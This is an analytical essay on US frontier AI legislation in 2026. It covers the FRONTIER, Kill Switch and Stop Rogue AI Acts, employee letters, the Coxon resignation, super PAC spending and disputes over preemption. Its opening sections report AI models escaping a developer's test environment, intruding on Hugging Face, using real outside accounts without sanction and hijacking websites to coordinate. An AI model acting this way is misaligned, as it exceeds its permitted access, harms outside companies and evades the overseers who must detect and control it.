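The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the pandemic did. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable company, it showed that worse harm was possible, and most of Congress apparently learned of it when the public did. Other disclosures soon made such incidents look less rare. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed escapes from test environments about a week apart. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts.

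The incident had one weakness as a story for legislators, which was that the victim was a technology company that contained the damage and then thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. No parent or wrongly arrested man could testify about it.

### Which bills came first

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Draft of the Great American AI Act |
| Late June | Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act |
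| 13 July | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 22 July | Date on the printed text of the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 3 September | House members introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
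| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil a ban on superintelligence |

Accounts differ on whether the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced before or after the Hugging Face breach. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) both present the bill as a response to the breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review's headline, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, puts the bill first.

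Both accounts are partly right. According to the body of the Virtualization & Cloud Review article, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face commented publicly on the breach and eight days before OpenAI did. But Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, didn't introduce the bill until 23 July, when they cited the breach as a reason to pass it. So the breach did not lead to the text, though it may have affected when they introduced it.

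The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has a similar history. Its printed text is dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but a 74-page bill takes more than a day to write. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act. Six members introduced it, three from each party. In that announcement, Obernolte did not mention the incident, but Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that "just this week" one of the country's most advanced systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Congress's August recess was also close, which gives sponsors a reason to introduce bills in late July regardless of the news.

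The bill most clearly prompted by the incident is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover how to keep an inventory of agents, check what they do and record it in logs that nobody can alter. They would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Cybersecurity companies support the bill, perhaps because they sell the tools organisations would need to meet such standards.

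The bill is an odd remedy for what happened in July, because it covers customers who deploy agents in their offices, and the danger came from a developer testing its own unreleased model. A better inventory might have helped Hugging Face recognise the intruder sooner, but it would not have stopped the models from escaping.

The Kill Switch Act addresses the problem more directly. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down completely. The Homeland Security Department could order them to slow, restrict or stop a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Supporters include ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so organised groups were ready to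 use the event, as Birkland's theory requires.

A shutdown order only helps if somebody notices the problem. In a 10 August letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 29 House Democrats wrote that the intrusion seemed to have gone on for days before OpenAI noticed it. The bill's requirements to report incidents and preserve records may therefore matter as much as its shutdown power.

### What the incident changed

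Oversight changed more than legislation did. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and criticised its apparent failure to detect the attack in real time. The 29 Democrats who wrote in August, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent 23 questions and called for hearings and a full investigation. They asked how often models had got onto the internet without permission, and whether any had left notes for later models. Their party was in the minority and could not compel an answer. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says that OpenAI responded by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments, all already public.

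Hawley had more leverage because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. On 9 September, he wrote to Altman that OpenAI's handling of the test had been "reckless" and that the company had redacted many important details from its report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Blumenthal, his Democratic partner on the testing bill, sent Altman a separate letter the same day, citing new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their operations (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026).

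The incident also gave legislators a better argument. Trahan told Nextgov it was "the latest preview of the catastrophic risk" posed by the technology. In April, she could not have cited a case of a model escaping its developer's control and attacking a real company.

But the sponsors of each bill took the case as evidence for a different measure, whether audits, an off switch, better logs or, later, a ban. Responses to school shootings divide in a similar way, though there was less hostility here because most of the proposals are compatible. The division still left Congress without a single bill that all the alarmed members could vote for, the same problem that had stalled federal rules on facial recognition.

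### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal proposal, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in California's laws. It places heavier duties on companies that earn and spend more.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains such a model | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
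| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The bill would fill three gaps in SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a few general sentences. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so an escape like the one in July would probably count. The verifiers would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are good enough, which auditors in Illinois do not do.

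The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), however, defines "good enough" unusually: safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure cancer could use that test to justify a considerable chance of disaster. As in Illinois, the developer would also hire the verifier, though the government would license verifiers and could revoke a licence. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee unless it was guilty of wilful misconduct.

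The bill's emergency powers go further than anything the states have enacted. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control.

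The secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary judgment, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. A company could ask for a hearing and later go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than any other later bill with bipartisan support to SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, but it would let the developer proceed with a release until the secretary intervened.

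The same section would also take power away from the government, because it would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. According to Lieu's announcement, the Commerce Department had already used its export powers to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Companies might reasonably prefer a procedure with deadlines and a judge to improvised restrictions like these.

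In return for these duties, the bill would block states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about laws already in force, but the clause says that states may not "adopt or enforce" such rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws. Their attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties.

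Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says the preemption would last three years. That may be a holdover from the June draft, because the text introduced in July has no end date. Some AI safety advocates and Democrats dislike the bill because a permanent block is a larger concession than a temporary one. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, however, this bill would replace the three state laws with mostly stricter federal duties.

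### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. The number soon passed 1,200.

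The letter is mainly about AI systems that automate AI research, which might improve faster than people can understand or control them. It argues that no company or country can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It asks for more than the one-sentence statement of 2023 did, but much less than the pause letter.

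Employees are more credible witnesses than their employers because they know the work and risk their jobs by criticising it. Signing this letter took less courage than signing most, because the employers approved of it. Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A legislator could read that as a sign of rare agreement across the industry or as indirect lobbying.

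### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave a blunter warning. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened this in public.

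Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance within the next decade, and the admission that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

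Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public had meanwhile turned against the industry. Majorities began to oppose new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September at least 71% opposed one in their own area. Another possible explanation is that people took the warning more seriously just because so many others were repeating it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

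The breach at Hugging Face probably also helped Coxon's post. Sharma's post came five months before the breach, while Coxon's came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when readers could connect a general warning with a specific case. Hubinger's reply also mattered, because companies normally contradict departing critics, but here a senior scientist at the company agreed.

Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell". Hawley used the warnings in his letter to Altman, but wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of human extinction above 10%, when only Hubinger had given that figure, as a personal estimate. The error is small, but an opponent could use it to discredit the rest of the letter.

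### Is it marketing?

Critics had been calling such warnings advertising for months. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the administration's former top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023 and favours regulation, said that the companies' talk of slowing down came off as "pre-IPO marketing".

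Coxon had a good answer. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* says that he left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. That answer does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. But it would be strange to tell investors just before a share sale that the company has no plan for controlling its product, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that many people saw Hubinger's reply as a public relations blunder.

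The charge is stronger against the companies, which can gain from both regulation and hype, than against individual researchers. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and those who deny the danger also have money at stake. A legislator who can't judge the science would do better to ask for evidence that outsiders can check. The Hugging Face incident was more useful than any resignation because both companies involved confirmed it.

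### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was already working on a ban when Coxon resigned. He held a briefing on AI for senators on 16 September, and a week later he and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

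The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence didn't say how a regulator would recognise the systems it was banning, which the bill tries to do. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first half is vague, because AI already exceeds people at some mental tasks and the definition as reported doesn't say how many it would take. The second half describes the outcome people fear, but nobody has a safe way to test whether a system could cause it.

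Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but some on the right shared Sanders's concerns. That month he and Steve Bannon both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Trahan also spoke.

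### From "hoax" to a task force

President Trump was the main obstacle. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, he called fears about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, agreed that the warnings were overstated and said that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to. This misses the argument of "Pacing the Frontier", which had said that competition prevents companies from slowing themselves down.

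Three weeks later, Trump changed course. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

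These statements are less contradictory than they look. Trump came to accept that there was something to manage, but he wanted the executive branch to manage it. A task force places no duty on any company. Hawley had said in September that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

### The position in early December

In mid-September, Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had close to enough support to pass. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar on a bill they had not yet released. Cruz said that if both parties could agree, the Commerce Committee might hold a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not see any proposal ready for a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that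 week.

None of the new frontier AI bills appears to have had its own hearing, a markup or a floor vote by early December. They had reached the second of the five outcomes on the scale. A Senate committee had approved the limits on military AI, but in June, before the breach.

So far, the incident has acted like a focusing event that opened an agenda window but not a decision window. Five months is a short time to judge by, since Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. The comparison is limited, however, because that spill left oil on hundreds of miles of coast, where cameras could film it.

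The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads them in the House, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing about AI, and Trahan has said her bill should "just be the start". Lieu wants Congress to require kill switches. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so the likely next chair, wants strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

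The preemption clause is therefore the part of the FRONTIER Act most likely to change, although for many Republicans it is the main reason to support the bill. Any version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

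## Money, opponents and splits among advocates, 2025–2026

By autumn 2026, members of both parties in Congress said AI alarmed them, but the frontier AI bills had stalled. Supporters of the bills faced well-funded opponents and disagreed with one another about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether the AI companies were allies.

### Innovation, China and fifty sets of rules

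Opponents of regulation say it would delay what AI can do for medicine and the economy. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, calls for light rules that address the main worries without sacrificing innovation. Supporters reply that the main duties in the state laws apply only to companies earning over $500 million a year. This threshold protects start-ups but doesn't answer the worry about delay, because some advocates, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, now openly want the leading companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that delay can lead to deaths.

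A second worry is that China would overtake a more cautious United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson used this argument against a moratorium in September, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026). Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as limits on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But if that lead is only a few months, a pause of two or three months before each new generation of models could use up most of it. Amodei therefore also wants Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on safety.

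The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier AI development than for uses of AI. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definitions and thresholds, so a developer that complies with one state's law already meets much of what the others require. State laws on how people use AI vary far more. Yet the federal drafts would block state rules on developing frontier models and leave most of the laws on use in place.

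### Amodei's plan and "regulatory capture"

Critics had long accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They repeated the accusation on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

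The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), and it put off training its next model by six weeks.

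David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that compliance costs are largely fixed, so a big company with one family of models can absorb them, while businesses that run many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen give the safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. That reply partly concedes Sacks's point, because rules that covered small models would burden the firms he has in mind. A better reply is that a law can exempt those firms, as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do with thresholds for computing power and revenue. Whether Sacks is right will depend on where Congress sets the thresholds.

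Some people who favour regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Limiting the pace of development could keep the leading firm ahead, even if it cost smaller firms nothing.

But two of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-interest. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. The motive may well be mixed, so legislators would do better to ask who would gain from each clause.

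In September Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and not to pretend they needed anyone's permission. Amodei argues for a law because a voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that choose it. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December Congress had passed nothing to enforce it.

### The super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November 2026. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more.

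| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost its competitive Senate race and several House races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm) | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
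| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, and unions of teachers and professors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | The same | All six of its targets lost |

Other totals measure different things. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, from another tracker. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders, which combines Anthropic's money with that of its opponents.

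Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Little of this appears in the count of election spending, which may be because of pledges, issue advertising and running costs. Greg Brockman had just withdrawn a $25 million donation under pressure from tech workers, so the gift in the table is presumably a different one.

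*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an industry-funded effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. The main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026.

### Did safety money win?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that the safety groups "won big". But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and one would expect most of the safety groups' successes in a wave of that size.

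Public First's record is the best evidence that its money was not decisive. The group supported candidates of both parties, hoping to get similar rules from each. Four of its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. Four of its Republicans lost, though they should have done better if the group's money had been decisive. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, but the cryptocurrency industry had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

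Every candidate targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. Their record is usually given as 11 out of 11, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten people. Nine were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Amazon's software had falsely matched to an arrest photo in 2018. He had the support of Leading the Future and lost to a democratic socialist. The national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, though a single race doesn't prove much.

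Leading the Future's defeats should be interpreted with the same caution. Gage lists three competitive races that the group lost, while Hashim considers only the South Carolina Senate race competitive. The group backed Republicans in all three races. In Florida's 25th district, it backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican backed by Public First.

The June Democratic primary in which Bores ran was the fairest test, because every candidate belonged to the same party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second. The industry could claim to have beaten a candidate who wrote a frontier AI law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

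Much of the remaining money could not have changed who won. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White uses the main cryptocurrency super PAC to show how this kind of spending makes a group's record look better. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Advertisements funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an online advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Winning with advertisements like these does not show that voters support a candidate's position on AI.

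In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres, a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter can have several major factors. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, published by The Information, partly attributes the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since AI may have added a little to a victory that would have happened anyway.

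How legislators interpret the result may matter more than whether they are right. Industry money works partly through fear, because a member who expects an expensive attack may avoid the subject. Members who watched Leading the Future lose have less reason to be afraid. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, already treats the election as a vote for guardrails.

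### What the anger over data centres produces

Far more people are angry about AI's effects on their own lives than have thought about alignment. Residents object to data centres that raise their power bills, workers fear for their jobs, and parents worry about chatbots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress and governor. Opposition to data centres unites left-wing critics of technology companies with many of Trump's voters.

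Gage distinguishes safety groups, which fear what advanced AI might do, from populists, who object to the people who control it. The two groups often support the same candidates but don't necessarily want the same laws. Taxing or breaking up the few rich companies that own AI would address the populists' objection, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning the wrong goals.

In November 2026, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for companies seeking tax breaks. These are binding rules, the fourth of the five outcomes, which no federal frontier AI bill has reached. But they govern buildings and taxes, so a company can still build in the next county and train the same model there without testing it.

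The measures might still slow AI down. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A slowdown would give researchers more time, but the measures would not require developers to use it for safety.

Congress showed the same preference in September. In the week after Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, the House had scheduled a floor vote on a bill about who pays for data centres' electrical equipment, Saunders reports, but it had not scheduled one on any frontier safety bill.

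The broad coalition has helped frontier AI laws mainly by defending them. To defeat the 2025 moratorium, its members only had to agree that states should keep their powers, but to write a new law they have to agree on its contents. The Great American AI Act, which combined frontier safety with provisions for workers, drew opposition from labour groups, civil society and industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anger over data centres has made Congress more attentive, which helps alignment advocates, but they will have to get their own clauses into whatever it passes.

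### Preemption divides the advocates

Safety groups faced a hard choice over the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The bill would have created federal duties on catastrophic risk and loss of control, which they had wanted for years, but it would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports objections from two advocates. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a spokesman for Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard should "protect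 at least as much as it preempts".

A later bill could meet Steinhauser's test, which compares the federal duties with the state laws they replace, if its duties were strong enough. The FRONTIER Act arguably comes close on frontier safety, since most of its duties are stricter than the states'. But stricter federal duties would not resolve Carson's objection, which is that states must remain free to respond to dangers nobody has yet foreseen.

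Trahan's office argued that frontier standards belong at the federal level and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them. The case for federal standards has considerable merit, because a model trained in California can do harm in every state. The risk is that Congress passes one law and then doesn't update it for a decade.

Advocates also disagree about which state laws they could give up. Mowshowitz, a safety commentator, would allow some federal preemption of state laws on labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. Parents' groups have the opposite priorities. The federal drafts favour these groups by leaving states free to protect minors, as Trump's 2025 order did.

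The election has improved the advocates' bargaining position, though perhaps less than they hope. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and has narrower preemption. He estimated on election night that Democrats could have as many as 56 senators and 261 House members. With that many, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a veto. Londono expects the threat of a veto to force a lighter law. Advocates who refuse any preemption are therefore betting that Trump will sign a bill without it, or that the state laws are good enough until he leaves office.

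### Working with the labs or against them

The Center for AI Safety and Anthropic were on roughly the same side by the end of the fight over SB 1047. But on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about. The statement also says that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

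The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. But Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, also signed, as did Tim Estes, chairman of the Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that Gage counts as an ally of Leading the Future. The statement doesn't ask Congress for a bill. These signatories distrust Anthropic for very different reasons and would be unlikely to support the same one.

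Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and its rivals have to match them. He says job candidates help by telling other companies which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

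Groups that lobby legislators face a more practical choice. Anthropic's $40 million made Public First a serious opponent for Leading the Future, and the company's support helped pass the laws in California and Illinois. But the money makes the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe. Company leaders are also becoming poor messengers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) says lawmakers increasingly see them as a political liability.

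Attacking Anthropic therefore helps advocates answer legislators who suspect that AI safety is a front for the company, since a leading safety group has now denounced it just before its share sale. But the attack also helps Sacks and anyone else who opposes Amodei's plan, because they can quote the phrase "self-serving regulation" and point out that safety advocates wrote it.

Employees have opposed company leaders without leaving the industry. Their donations helped fund Guardrails Alliance, and pressure from tech workers led Brockman to withdraw his money from Leading the Future. Critics of Anthropic can support parts of its proposals without trusting the company. Mowshowitz considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, but strongly agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter frontier laws and that developers should remain liable for the harm they cause.
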